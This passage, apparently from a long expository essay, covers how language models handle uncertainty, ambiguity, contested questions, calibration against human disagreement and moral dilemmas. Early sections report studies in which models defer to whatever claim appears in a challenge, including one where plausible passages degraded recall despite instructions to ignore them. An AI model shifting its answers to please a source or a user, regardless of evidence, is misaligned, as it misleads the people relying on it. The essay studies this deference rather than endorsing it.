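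On the clearly false claims, average scores ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B, and Qi and Lerman describe the models as immune. However, they also report that the models shifted one to two points towards these claims when the source was the WHO. Average scores were higher on the absolute claims, from 0.14 for Qwen to 0.73 for Llama.

Comparisons between models are uncertain because each model was tested on its own set of statements, and some were strange. For example, Qwen's statement about walking was that 10,000 steps a day raises cardiovascular mortality compared with 7,500. Rejecting that statement doesn't show that a model is unduly resistant to contrary information.

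The researchers could read the internal probabilities of Qwen and Llama. They calculated the entropy over the seven ratings and derived two measures from it: the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty its probabilities imply, and the change in entropy after the challenge. In Qwen, the size of the Trust Elasticity score correlated with the confidence gap (0.18) but not significantly with the change in entropy. In Llama, it correlated with the change in entropy (0.19) but not with the confidence gap.

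These links are weak, accounting for only 3% to 4% of the variation. The contrast between the models also disappeared when the researchers correlated ranks instead of raw values, with the change in entropy becoming the stronger measure in Qwen as well, at 0.33. The correlation for Qwen's confidence gap also varied by type of claim, from 0.45 for exaggerated claims to −0.41 for false ones. Qi and Lerman stress that they found associations, not causes. A change in entropy is especially hard to interpret as a cause because it compares the model before and after the challenge, and a model that changes its rating will often change its probabilities too.

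### Uncertainty or deference

If a model changes its answer because it is uncertain, it should shift more when it was less sure beforehand and when the new evidence is better. If it is merely deferring, it may adopt whatever claim appears in the latest text.

Several of the health results look like deference. Before the challenge, Llama's entropy was close to zero on claims about the ketogenic diet and ice baths, yet its Trust Elasticity scores on them were among its highest. Grok-3 moved two to three points on the ketogenic diet whether the challenge came from a Reddit user with a pilot study or the WHO with a large trial. The instruction to re-evaluate the claim "in light of this new information" may have encouraged this deference.

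GPT-4o responded more to the source. On 10 of the 12 claims, a professor or the WHO moved it further than a Reddit user or a dietitian in at least three quarters of the comparisons, even though the evidence was equally weak. Giving the WHO more weight is sensible because it is less likely to misreport a study, but its authority doesn't make a pilot study of 24 people more informative. These results don't show whether GPT-4o was responding to the sources' reliability or their authority.

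Deference to the user can't fully explain these results either. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its accuracy when given plausible passages, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. A model that was only trying to comply would have answered from memory. The passages seem to have interfered with recall. Implausible passages had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the model was partly responding to the passages' content.

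Yielding is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty on its own, but combining it with the spread of answers might help to distinguish the two running examples. One good document should change a model's answers about the missing birthday a lot, but change its answers about Nixon's retirement date much less if the model has learned both conflicting dates from many pages. Resistance alone would not identify the disputed date, because a model also resists when it has firmly stored a single answer. A wide spread of answers that one document barely changes would be stronger evidence of a conflict.

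## Interpretations that do not fit the case

An answer can be wrong even when all the evidence is accurate and relevant, if the model used to interpret it doesn't fit the case, as when someone applies the adult dosing rule to a child. "Model" here means any set of assumptions that turns evidence into an answer, such as a formula, a person's habits of thought or a language model.

An interpretation can fail to fit in at least three ways. A statistical model can exclude the true explanation, which statisticians call misspecification. The assumptions behind an answer can be out of date or apply to a different country, as when someone uses last year's rules to answer a question about this year's taxes. And a question can have several meanings when the model accounts for only one. In each case a model can be confident and wrong, because its uncertainty estimate covers only the possibilities its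 assumptions allow.

### Two coins counted as one

Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Someone flips each coin 50 times and records the results without noting which coin produced them. An analyst who believes there was only one coin sees 50 heads in 100 flips and tries to estimate that coin's chance of heads.

If the analyst starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the updated probabilities centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The analyst is therefore about 95% sure that the chance of heads lies between 0.40 and 0.60, but the true chance for each coin is far outside that range. After 10,000 flips with the same share of heads, the range would be ten times narrower, from 0.49 to 0.51, and would still exclude both coins.

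The formal measures of uncertainty don't reveal the mistake. As with the mixed restaurant review, vacuity is close to zero, and nearly all of the 1 bit of entropy in the forecast for the next flip counts as aleatoric, or irreducible, under the usual formula. Yet learning which coin comes next would reduce the entropy by more than half, to 0.47 bits.

Asking more analysts wouldn't help if they all made the same assumption. If ten analysts each received 100 pooled flips, nearly all of their estimates would fall between 0.4 and 0.6, but their agreement would not show whether there was one coin. Language models trained on much the same text can agree for the same reason. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on which models the analysis allows. With only one language model, the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty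 even if the model lacks knowledge.

The order of the flips might expose the error. If all the flips of the first coin came first, there would be about 45 heads in the first half and 5 in the second, which is practically impossible for a single coin. But if someone picked a coin at random before each flip and didn't record which one it was, the results would look exactly like those of a fair coin. A forecast of 50% would then be right for a randomly picked coin and wrong only for someone asking about the particular coin in their hand.

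Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of uncertainty that arise from such choices. Model uncertainty comes from simplifying assumptions, and scenario uncertainty comes from choosing, for example, a time horizon or a geographical scale. They class both as epistemic because more evidence can reduce them. In the coin example, whether more evidence helps depends on its kind. Labelling each existing flip would correct the analyst's false belief, but another 10,000 unlabelled flips would strengthen it.

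### Answers from another time or place

A language model is in a similar position to the analyst if its training text mixes answers from different years or countries without labelling them. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria.

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) collected questions like this one, whose answers depend on when or where someone asks. They estimated that such questions made up about 16.5% of NQ-Open, a widely used set of Google searches. Retrieval systems given an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia were about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the systems' training data was collected than on those whose answers had stayed the same. Accuracy was also about 10 points lower for rarely mentioned places than for common ones.

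Those systems were much weaker than current models, and questions whose answers change may be harder for other reasons. Still, the first result suggests that a system sometimes keeps giving an old answer even when it is supplied with new documents.

Tests of language models go out of date as well. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that still gave Beijing as the correct answer when asking where the next Winter Olympics would be. By 2025 the answer was Milan, and it changed again after the 2026 Games. A page naming Beijing was accurate when someone wrote it, so the error comes from applying the page to the wrong year rather than from false evidence.

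The EverGreenQA dataset has 4,757 questions in seven languages, each labeled by whether its answer changes over time. On a sample of 400 questions, the correlations between these labels and two measures of uncertainty based on token probabilities ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 across 11 models, so a model can show little uncertainty about an answer that has probably expired.

Many models did better when the researchers asked them whether a question's answer would change. On a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, GPT-4.1 got 0.81 and Llama 3.1 70B got 0.88, compared with 0.64 for guessing. Two Phi-3 models did worse than guessing, and a small classifier trained for the task got 0.91. As with contradictory tax problems, a separate check can find a problem that doesn't show in the model's ordinary answers.

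### One meaning for a question that has several

The earlier finding that more than half of the natural questions in one dataset are ambiguous comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions that people had typed into Google. One question was in which season Meredith and Derek get married in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, 39% were unclear about an event, like this one; 23% were unclear about a person or thing; and 13% depended on when they were asked.

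Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after someone had read the evidence. The question "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" looks clear until the reader learns that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A model that had learned only one of these dates would have no sign that the question was ambiguous. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats ambiguity as relative to whoever interprets the question. This fits how people use the word, but it also means that a question can seem clear to a model because the model knows too little.

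Min and colleagues' figure is probably too high, because some of their questions have several answers but only one meaning. Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers to "Where is the Colosseum?", whereas the capital of Georgia is Tbilisi or Atlanta depending on which Georgia the user means. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. Under this definition, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are clear. One of them is where the oldest bristlecone pine is, for which the answers are a peak, a state and a country.

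The distinction matters for any method that measures only how varied a model's answers are. In a test with Qwen2.5-14B, a detector based on the entropy of the answers labelled almost every question ambiguous.

### Measuring how much depends on the frame

Suppose two countries' medical guidelines recommend different drugs for the same condition, and 60% of the relevant texts in a model's training data follow country A's guideline while the rest follow country B's. If the user doesn't name a country and the model recommends each drug as often as the texts do, the entropy of its answers is 0.97 bits. If the user names a country and the model knows both guidelines, the entropy falls to zero, because all of the uncertainty came from not knowing which country's guideline applied.

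The general formula is

H(Y) = I(Y;F) + H(Y|F),

where Y is the answer and F is the frame. H(Y) is the total entropy when nobody has specified the frame. H(Y|F) is the entropy that remains once someone has, averaged over the possible frames according to their probabilities. I(Y;F), the mutual information, is the difference between the two, or the average amount of uncertainty that learning the frame would remove.

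Suppose the model assigns all its probability to the correct drug for country A but splits it evenly between two drugs for country B. Once the country is named, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits for country A and 1 bit for country B, for an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. The total is 1.37 bits, so the frame accounts for 0.97 of them. Asking the user which country they live in would remove 0.97 bits on average, and looking up country B's guideline would remove the other 0.4.

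The table applies the formula to these cases and to earlier examples, with all figures in bits.

| Case | Total | Due to the frame | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guidelines, both known | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Two guidelines, country B's uncertain | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Next flip of one of the two coins | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Nixon's retirement date, two published dates | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obscure birthday, two guesses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

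The share of texts that follow a country's guideline is a poor estimate of the probability that the user lives there. If country A published many more texts and its share rose to 90%, the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.47 bits. The model would look more certain, but the chance of a correct answer for a user in country B would fall from 40% to 10%. As with the coins, more data can increase confidence in an interpretation that doesn't fit the case.

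A model might even assume country A every time, so its sampled answers to the original question would have zero entropy. Finding the hidden disagreement requires asking about each country separately and comparing the answers.

### Input clarification ensembling

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method that needs no access to a model's weights.

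1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" refers to the US.
2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times, and answers with the same meaning go into one group.
3. The method pools the answers to all the clarified questions and calculates the entropy of the pool, which is H(Y).
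4. It then calculates the entropy for each clarified question separately and subtracts the average, H(Y|F), from the total. The difference measures how much the answers depend on the clarification.

Clarifications can expose an assumption that a model makes by default, such as that every user lives in country A. But this works only if the clarifications include an alternative to that assumption. If none of the first model's clarifications include country B, the measured effect of the frame is zero.

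Hou and colleagues tested whether the score could separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, using 200 questions from AmbigQA. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answered, a randomly chosen ambiguous question scored higher than a randomly chosen clear one 71.7% of the time. The figure for semantic entropy was 54.9%, and guessing would give 50%. With the dataset's human-written clarifications in place of GPT-4's, the 71.7% rose to 89.8%, which suggests that finding the other meanings is the hardest step.

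The method did better, at 81.3%, on AmbigInst, a set of instructions that the researchers deliberately made ambiguous. As a further check, they clarified the questions and instructions in both datasets a second time. The part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity dropped sharply, as it should if the first clarification had worked.

Later tests found a smaller advantage. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate the clarifications and two other models to answer. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) repeated the AmbigQA test with GPT-4 and added AmbiEnt, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another when the wording may be ambiguous. The table shows how often each method gave the ambiguous item the higher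 score.

| Test | Answering model | Semantic entropy | Input clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 71.7% |
| AmbigQA, Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 | 53.3% | 63.5% |
| AmbigQA, Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 46.1% | 59.5% |
| AmbigQA, Lee, Yoon and Lee | GPT-4 | 57.2% | 60.7% |
| AmbiEnt, Lee, Yoon and Lee | GPT-5.4 mini | 57.6% | 55.4% |

Each of the first three rows is based on 200 questions, so chance alone could move a figure by about seven points in either direction. Even so, every later result is lower than the original one. In the GPT-4 test, a simple measure of how many different answers the model gave did as well as input clarification, at 60.9%. The idea behind the formula may be sound, since the human-written clarifications worked well, but models don't yet find enough of the relevant meanings by themselves.

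Both later papers propose improvements. Walha and colleagues keep the formula but measure the similarity between two answers on a continuous scale, instead of sorting answers into groups as the original method does. This raised the result for Phi-4 to 69.2% on AmbigQA and from 71.7% to 86.4% on AmbigInst. For Llama 4 Maverick on AmbigQA, it added less than one percentage point.

Lee, Yoon and Lee divide the effect of the frame among the ambiguous phrases in a question. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", the man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a business or the side of a river. Clarifying that he is a bank robber also settles which bank it is, so the effect of clarifying one phrase depends on which others are already clear. The method averages each phrase's effect over every possible order of clarifying them. With GPT-5.4 mini, it reached 77.7% on AmbiEnt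 but was slightly worse than the original method on AmbigQA.

A score for each phrase also shows the user what to clarify. In a simulated medical interview, the method flagged the phrase "pretty dark" in a patient's description of phlegm. The phrase could mean pus or blood, and the doctor next asked whether there was any blood in the phlegm.

### What remains after clarification

Hou and colleagues call the part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity aleatoric and treat the rest as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, though they acknowledge that this departs from the traditional meaning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that Hou and colleagues propose reducing aleatoric uncertainty by asking the user, even though it is irreducible by definition. The objection is correct, but it concerns the label and does not affect the calculation.

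A more serious problem is that the remaining part mixes ignorance with conflicting evidence about clear questions. The table of examples gives identical figures for Nixon's retirement date, where the evidence conflicts, and the obscure birthday, where the model lacks knowledge. Neither depends on a missing frame, since everyone agrees on which Nixon and which retirement the first question is about. The formula therefore separates out only the conflict that a missing frame produces.

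The remainder also includes compatible answers, like the desert animals in the earlier example. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, point out that "What are the renewable energy sources?" is clear but has several correct answers, so no clarification would reduce them to one.

A model can be wrong even when the remainder is zero. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) explains that the remainder is zero whenever each clarification leads to a single answer, even if different clarifications lead to different answers. A model that confidently recommended the wrong drug for each country would also have a remainder of zero.

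### Whether a complete frame removes every conflict

Many conflicts between answers disappear when the question is more specific. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. The answer is mafic rock for the oceanic crust and granite for the continental crust. Someone might argue that all conflicts come from missing frames like this one, and that any two answers would stop conflicting if the question were specific enough.

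Another of their examples is the question of whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. They attribute the disagreement to competing evidence, because Roman institutions collapsed while intellectual life flourished in the Islamic world and under the Carolingian kings. But specifying a region, a century and a meaning of "dark" would probably remove much of this disagreement too.

A harder test is the question of whether anyone other than Lee Harvey Oswald fired at President Kennedy in Dallas on 22 November 1963. The question specifies the people, the place and the date, and there is little doubt about what "fired at" means. Yet the Warren Commission and the House committee disagree on the answer. If a model gives each answer half the time, it has one bit of uncertainty, and no ordinary clarification of the question reduces it.

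The claim that frames explain every conflict becomes true by definition if a frame can include the answer or a decision about which evidence to believe. For example, a defender of the objection could add "assuming that the Warren Commission's evidence is reliable" to one version of the question and "assuming that the committee's evidence is reliable" to another. Each version would then have a single answer, and the formula would attribute the whole bit of uncertainty to the frame. The same method works for any question. Adding "assuming that the birthday is 3 July" to a question about an obscure person's birthday removes all uncertainty about the answer but provides no information about when they were born.

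A better test is whether both answers could be right for different users or circumstances. Both drug recommendations can be right because patients live in different countries, and where a patient lives is part of the frame. The two answers about a second gunman can't both be right, because trusting the Warren Commission or a different report is a reading of the evidence and doesn't change who fired.

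A system that writes clarifications should therefore leave out any that only say which source to believe. Otherwise it might treat the Kennedy question as ambiguous and ask the user to settle it. The test is harder to apply when the frame is a value judgment, such as how much wetland the Guadiana basin should have, because there may be no fact that makes either answer right.

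## Questions that have no ground truth

Researchers have nothing to score a model's response against when nobody can prove the true answer to a question, or when there may not be one. For example, nobody can prove whether a second gunman fired at President Kennedy, even though one either did or didn't. The question of how much wetland the Guadiana basin should have may have no true answer.

### Five ways to lack an answer

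The table separates five cases.

| Case | Example | Does a true answer exist? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact nobody has yet established | Is there intelligent life elsewhere in the universe? | Yes | New observations |
| A fact nobody can establish any more | How many hairs did Julius Caesar have on his head when he died? | Yes | Nothing |
| A dispute among experts over shared evidence | Two radiologists study one scan. Does it show a tumour? | Yes | A biopsy |
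| A vague concept | Was Caesar, who was losing his hair, bald? | Disputed | A decision about where to draw the line |
| A question of value or taste | Was Matisse a better artist than Picasso? | Disputed | Disputed |

Nobody knows how many hairs Caesar had because the evidence is missing, whereas the radiologists have plenty of evidence and read it differently. Even an exact count of his hairs would not settle whether Caesar was bald. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that a precise number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but that nobody can know what it is. Others think the question has no true answer in borderline cases.

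Datasets of unanswerable questions tend to mix these cases. For *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to write 3,437 questions without a definitive answer and matched them with about as many ordinary ones. The unanswerable questions include 437 unsolved problems, 659 questions about the future and 676 "controversial" questions, whose answers depend on the person, such as how to describe happiness. The collection also includes the watermelon question. The categories can overlap. Beigi and colleagues call the nature of consciousness a controversial unknown, but it could just as well be an unsolved scientific problem.

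Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether models express uncertainty about the unanswerable questions but not the ordinary ones. At the setting where models misclassified both kinds of question equally often, GPT-4 misclassified about 25% of each, compared with 50% for guessing. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters misclassified 45%. Training it on the dataset cut this to 25%, but the share of ordinary questions it answered correctly fell from 33% to 22%.

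These models are old, and the scoring has a limitation that would affect newer ones too. Answers counted as uncertain if they resembled any phrase on a list that included both "It is not known" and "There is no right answer". A model could therefore get full credit for replying that the right description of happiness is not yet known. The test measures whether a model expresses uncertainty, but not whether it can distinguish questions whose answer is undiscovered from questions that have no right answer.

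### Whether people can disagree without a mistake

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2003) describes Olivia and Felicity, who both know the works of Matisse and Picasso well. Olivia believes Matisse is better, and Felicity believes Picasso is. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks most people would say that Olivia and Felicity's disagreement is faultless. He doesn't think every dispute about taste is, since someone who thinks one actress is prettier than another may have forgotten what the other looked like.

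A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible.

1. Either Matisse is better than Picasso or he is not.
2. If he is, Felicity believes something untrue. If he is not, Olivia does.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. Therefore, one of them has made a mistake.

Olivia and Felicity wouldn't disagree if Olivia meant only that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity that she prefers Picasso. Kölbel objects that people distinguish preferring a painter from thinking him better. After looking at more paintings, Olivia might decide that she was wrong to think Matisse better, though it would still be true that she had preferred him. Treating judgements of taste as expressions of feeling that are neither true nor false doesn't solve the problem either. If such judgements can't contradict each other, there is no disagreement, and if they can, Kölbel can restate the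 argument without the word "true".

His own solution changes the third step. He proposes that truth is relative to a perspective, and that a mistake is a belief that isn't true from the believer's own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then both be right, but people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room can't, because everyone's perspective on that topic has to match. Children learn this difference as they learn to talk. A teacher corrects a child who miscounts the chairs, but not one who calls chocolate ice cream delicious when the teacher dislikes it.

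This explains disputes about ice cream well, but someone still has to decide which topics allow different perspectives. Baker argues in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement* that relativists have trouble explaining why only some disputes about art seem faultless. The problem is more serious for morality. Kölbel lists moral value as a candidate for faultless disagreement, yet few people would consider a dispute about slavery faultless.

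Moral realists reply that a moral question can have a true answer that people fail to find. On this view, the many past societies that accepted slavery were wrong, however widely people agreed. Realists can still explain why both sides of a dispute may seem blameless. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that one side may hold a false belief even though both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a similar account for morality. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, goes further, arguing that two people who have all the relevant information and use the same standards can disagree without fault, though only one is right.

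Kölbel finds it puzzling that a fully informed thinker who reasons flawlessly could end up with a false belief. If the evidence didn't settle the question, a careful thinker should have withheld judgment. This objection is strong against Davis's version, but it has less force in ordinary moral disputes, where nobody is fully informed. People in those disputes can reason well and still be wrong, just as a doctor can follow good practice and still give the wrong diagnosis. Long disagreement about a moral question is therefore poor evidence that it has no answer.

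### Concepts that stay in dispute

Some disputes persist because people disagree about what a word should apply to. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagines a bowling game with no points and no judges, where the team that plays best is the champion. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in height or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and try to win over the rest, so they are disputing both the title and the standard for awarding it.

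Gallie's main political example is democracy. People who call a government democratic usually mean it as praise, and the achievement they are praising has several parts. Some put the majority's power to choose and remove governments first, while others emphasise equal access to political office or the continuous participation of citizens. New circumstances can change what counts as a democratic achievement, and each side knows that others use the word differently.

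Gallie argues that the sides share an original example which they all claim to follow. This is his answer to the objection that the teams are simply playing different games, which would make "democracy" ambiguous in the same way as "Georgia". For the teams, the example is an earlier way of playing that everyone admires, and for democrats it is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. He also requires that continued competition plausibly help to develop what the example achieved. He is less sure that democracy meets this condition, because the competition might inflame conflicts between nations instead.

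If Gallie is right, clarifying the question won't end the dispute. Suppose a model is unsure whether a country is democratic, but answers with certainty once the user supplies a definition. The formula for separating out the effect of the frame would attribute all the uncertainty to the missing definition. But people who accept different definitions would still disagree, because each side thinks its own definition is correct.

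Gallie thought that no argument could resolve such disputes, although they are "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". He contrasts them with disputes between scientific theories, which shared methods usually settle eventually. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) applies the idea outside politics, to arguments in medical schools about "professionalism" and "competence". A model asked whether a student behaved professionally faces a factual question about what the student did and a contested one about what the profession should value.

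### Whether disagreement should lower confidence

*Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of two diners who agree to leave a 12% tip but work out different amounts. At least one has made an error. Philosophers disagree about how confident each diner should remain if the two are equally good at arithmetic.

Conciliationists, such as David Christensen and Adam Elga, think that two diners who get different answers to the same sum should both become less confident. Suppose each diner gets such sums right 90% of the time, independently of the other. The chance that only the first is right is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the same is true for the second. The chance that both are wrong is 0.01. If two wrong answers always differ, the diners disagree 19% of the time, and each is right in about 47% of those cases (0.09/0.19). Learning that they disagree should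 therefore nearly halve each diner's confidence.

Thomas Kelly has argued against automatically giving both opinions equal weight. The diner who calculated correctly has better support for the answer than the one who made a mistake, and the disagreement doesn't change that. But the mistaken diner may feel equally well supported. The diners can redo the sum, while the two radiologists may have no such check until the biopsy.

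The calculation assumes there is a correct answer. On Kölbel's view, Felicity's opinion gives Olivia no reason to doubt that Matisse is better, because Olivia's belief only has to be true from her own perspective. If moral realism is true, a moral dispute is more like the restaurant bill, and disagreement with an equally thoughtful person should be some reason for doubt. This creates a problem for the view Davis defends, because if both people should lower their confidence once they learn of the disagreement, neither is blameless for holding firm. Davis reports that the philosopher Crispin Wright abandoned the view for reasons related to conciliationism, but argues that Wright gave it up too soon.

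### Calibration without a correct answer

These disputes affect how researchers can judge a model's confidence. One argument concludes that calibration makes no sense for some questions.

1. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often its answers are correct.
2. Some questions have no correct answer.
3. Therefore, calibration is undefined for those questions.

The argument is valid, but it does not cover the questions about extraterrestrial life, Caesar's hairs and the scan. These have correct answers, so a model's confidence about them can be too high or too low even if nobody can currently measure the error. A developer might estimate the error from similar questions whose answers are known, but the estimate may not carry over. On the unsolved geometry conjectures described earlier, ChatGPT was far more overconfident than models usually are on ordinary tests.

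Whether the argument covers moral questions depends on one's view of moral truth. For a realist, moral questions have answers that are hard or impossible to check, like the question of how many hairs Caesar had. For Kölbel, an answer is correct relative to a perspective, so a researcher could score a model on whether it predicts what is true from a particular user's perspective. Calibration is undefined only if there is no correct answer of either sort.

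Researchers can always calculate a calibration score by treating one label as correct, even when a question has no ground truth. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) does this for judgements such as how formal a text is. Its main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Statistical corrections reduced GPT-5 mini's error from 0.316 to between 0.04 and 0.06. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell only from 0.353 to about 0.25, which is what stating 50% every time would give. The corrected confidence therefore matched average accuracy but gave almost no information about which labels were right, even assuming that formality has a right label.

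### Matching the spread of human answers

When a question has no ground truth, researchers often compare a model's probabilities with the share of people who give each answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgements on each of 4,645 items. For most items, people read a short text and decided whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers screened workers with easy items and blocked those who were careless, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the remaining disagreement.

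In one item, a text describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and people judge the statement that she is listening to music. In the original dataset, three of five people called the statement definitely correct, but when 100 people judged it, 93 chose "neither". With 100 judges, the most common answer changed for 25% of the items from one older dataset and 32% from another, though the researchers had chosen items on which the first five people were split. People still disagreed about other items, dividing 50 to 50 on whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

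Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used part of this dataset to show how the usual way of measuring calibration fails. They imagined a program that reproduces the human vote exactly. If 70% of people choose an answer, the program gives it 0.7. Researchers usually treat the majority's answer as correct, so the program is scored as right every time and its confidence of 0.7 looks 30 points too low. Its expected calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task.

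Baan and colleagues propose measuring, for each item, the distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each answer. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 where people split 70 to 30 is off by 0.2. Ordinary calibration error, by contrast, penalises agreement with the human vote. A standard correction reduced RoBERTa's ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the human vote only from 0.26 to 0.22.

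Their measure is better for studying how people answer, but it doesn't measure calibration in the original sense. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and 70% of people say yes. The model matches the vote, but the probability that "yes" is true could be almost anything.

| Question | Share who say yes | Probability that "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that 100 people judge independently, each with a 70% chance of being right | 70% | Almost 100%, starting from even odds |
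| A fact about which most people share a known misconception | 70% | Close to zero |
| A matter of taste on which there is no fact | 70% | No such probability |

The headphones example shows the same thing. "Neither" is the best answer because a person can wear headphones without listening to music, not because 93 people chose it. That reason applied equally when most of the first five people chose a different answer.

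A split vote doesn't show that anyone is uncertain. If half of the public resembled Olivia and half resembled Felicity, the vote would be evenly split even though everyone was sure. The figure of 0.7 correctly forecasts what a randomly chosen person from the same population would say, so a model that gives this figure should describe it as a share of people and specify the population.

Models don't yet closely match how people's answers divide on such questions. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that larger models were more confident than smaller ones in judgements about content moderation but differed more from human annotators. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research from the same year in which models only partly reproduced patterns of human disagreement, and the results differed between models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that, in dilemmas about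 whom a self-driving car should spare, larger models favoured the same options as most people but chose them almost every time, whereas people were more divided.

### Moral dilemmas

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a survey called MoralChoice and reports how 28 models answered it. The survey has 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers asked about each scenario in six ways, varying the wording and the order of the two options. They sampled ten answers to each version of an ambiguous scenario.

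Most models chose the obvious answer when there was one and were divided on the ambiguous scenarios. Seven models, including GPT-4, usually had a clear preference even on these, with an average entropy of 0.7 bits, or roughly an 80/20 split. The measured uncertainty also includes some refusals, because the researchers recorded an even split when a model gave no valid answer to one version of a question, although they had told models not to decline.

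GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between their choices. All four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that view than agreement among four people who reached it separately, because it may come from similar training on human preferences, as the researchers suspect. The models' clear preference isn't necessarily an error. If the dilemma has a true answer, they may have found it, and if it has none, their answers can't be false.

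Researchers still use the scenarios, for example to measure how often two AI agents make the same choice (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026). Other recent work suggests that a forced choice between two actions can hide points on which people agree. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement about what to do was only 0.32 to 0.36 (Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two people), but their agreement about what would be best for the person described was 0.92. They apparently agreed about who would benefit but not about how much that should count, so a model could answer part of such a question with confidence.

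Adding options can also reduce the conflict. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to each pair of actions. Models matched people's type of choice much better when people chose a new option, usually the compromise, than when they chose one of the original two. Some of the disagreement in surveys like MoralChoice may therefore come from leaving out the answer many people would prefer.

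Models and people may make the same choice for different reasons, which a comparison of vote shares would not detect. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the criteria that people and models listed for judging answers to moral dilemmas. Criteria that only people mentioned more often concerned consequences, while those that only models mentioned more often concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. This analysis used 100 of 500 dilemmas, chosen because people had listed many criteria that models missed, so the difference may be smaller in general.

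### How arguments move a model's position

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested whether arguments change models' positions on 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They tested five models on every issue and four more on the ten issues that divided the first five most. Each model had to choose a side after seeing no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one majority of arguments for one side, or equal numbers for each side. They used six neutral wordings and repeated each one 15 times.

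When given no arguments, models often heavily favored one side of an issue. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. All five models tested on the full set were this one-sided on 21 issues, including whether golf is a sport. That question has no obvious ground truth, since people who know all the facts about golf can still disagree about what a sport is.

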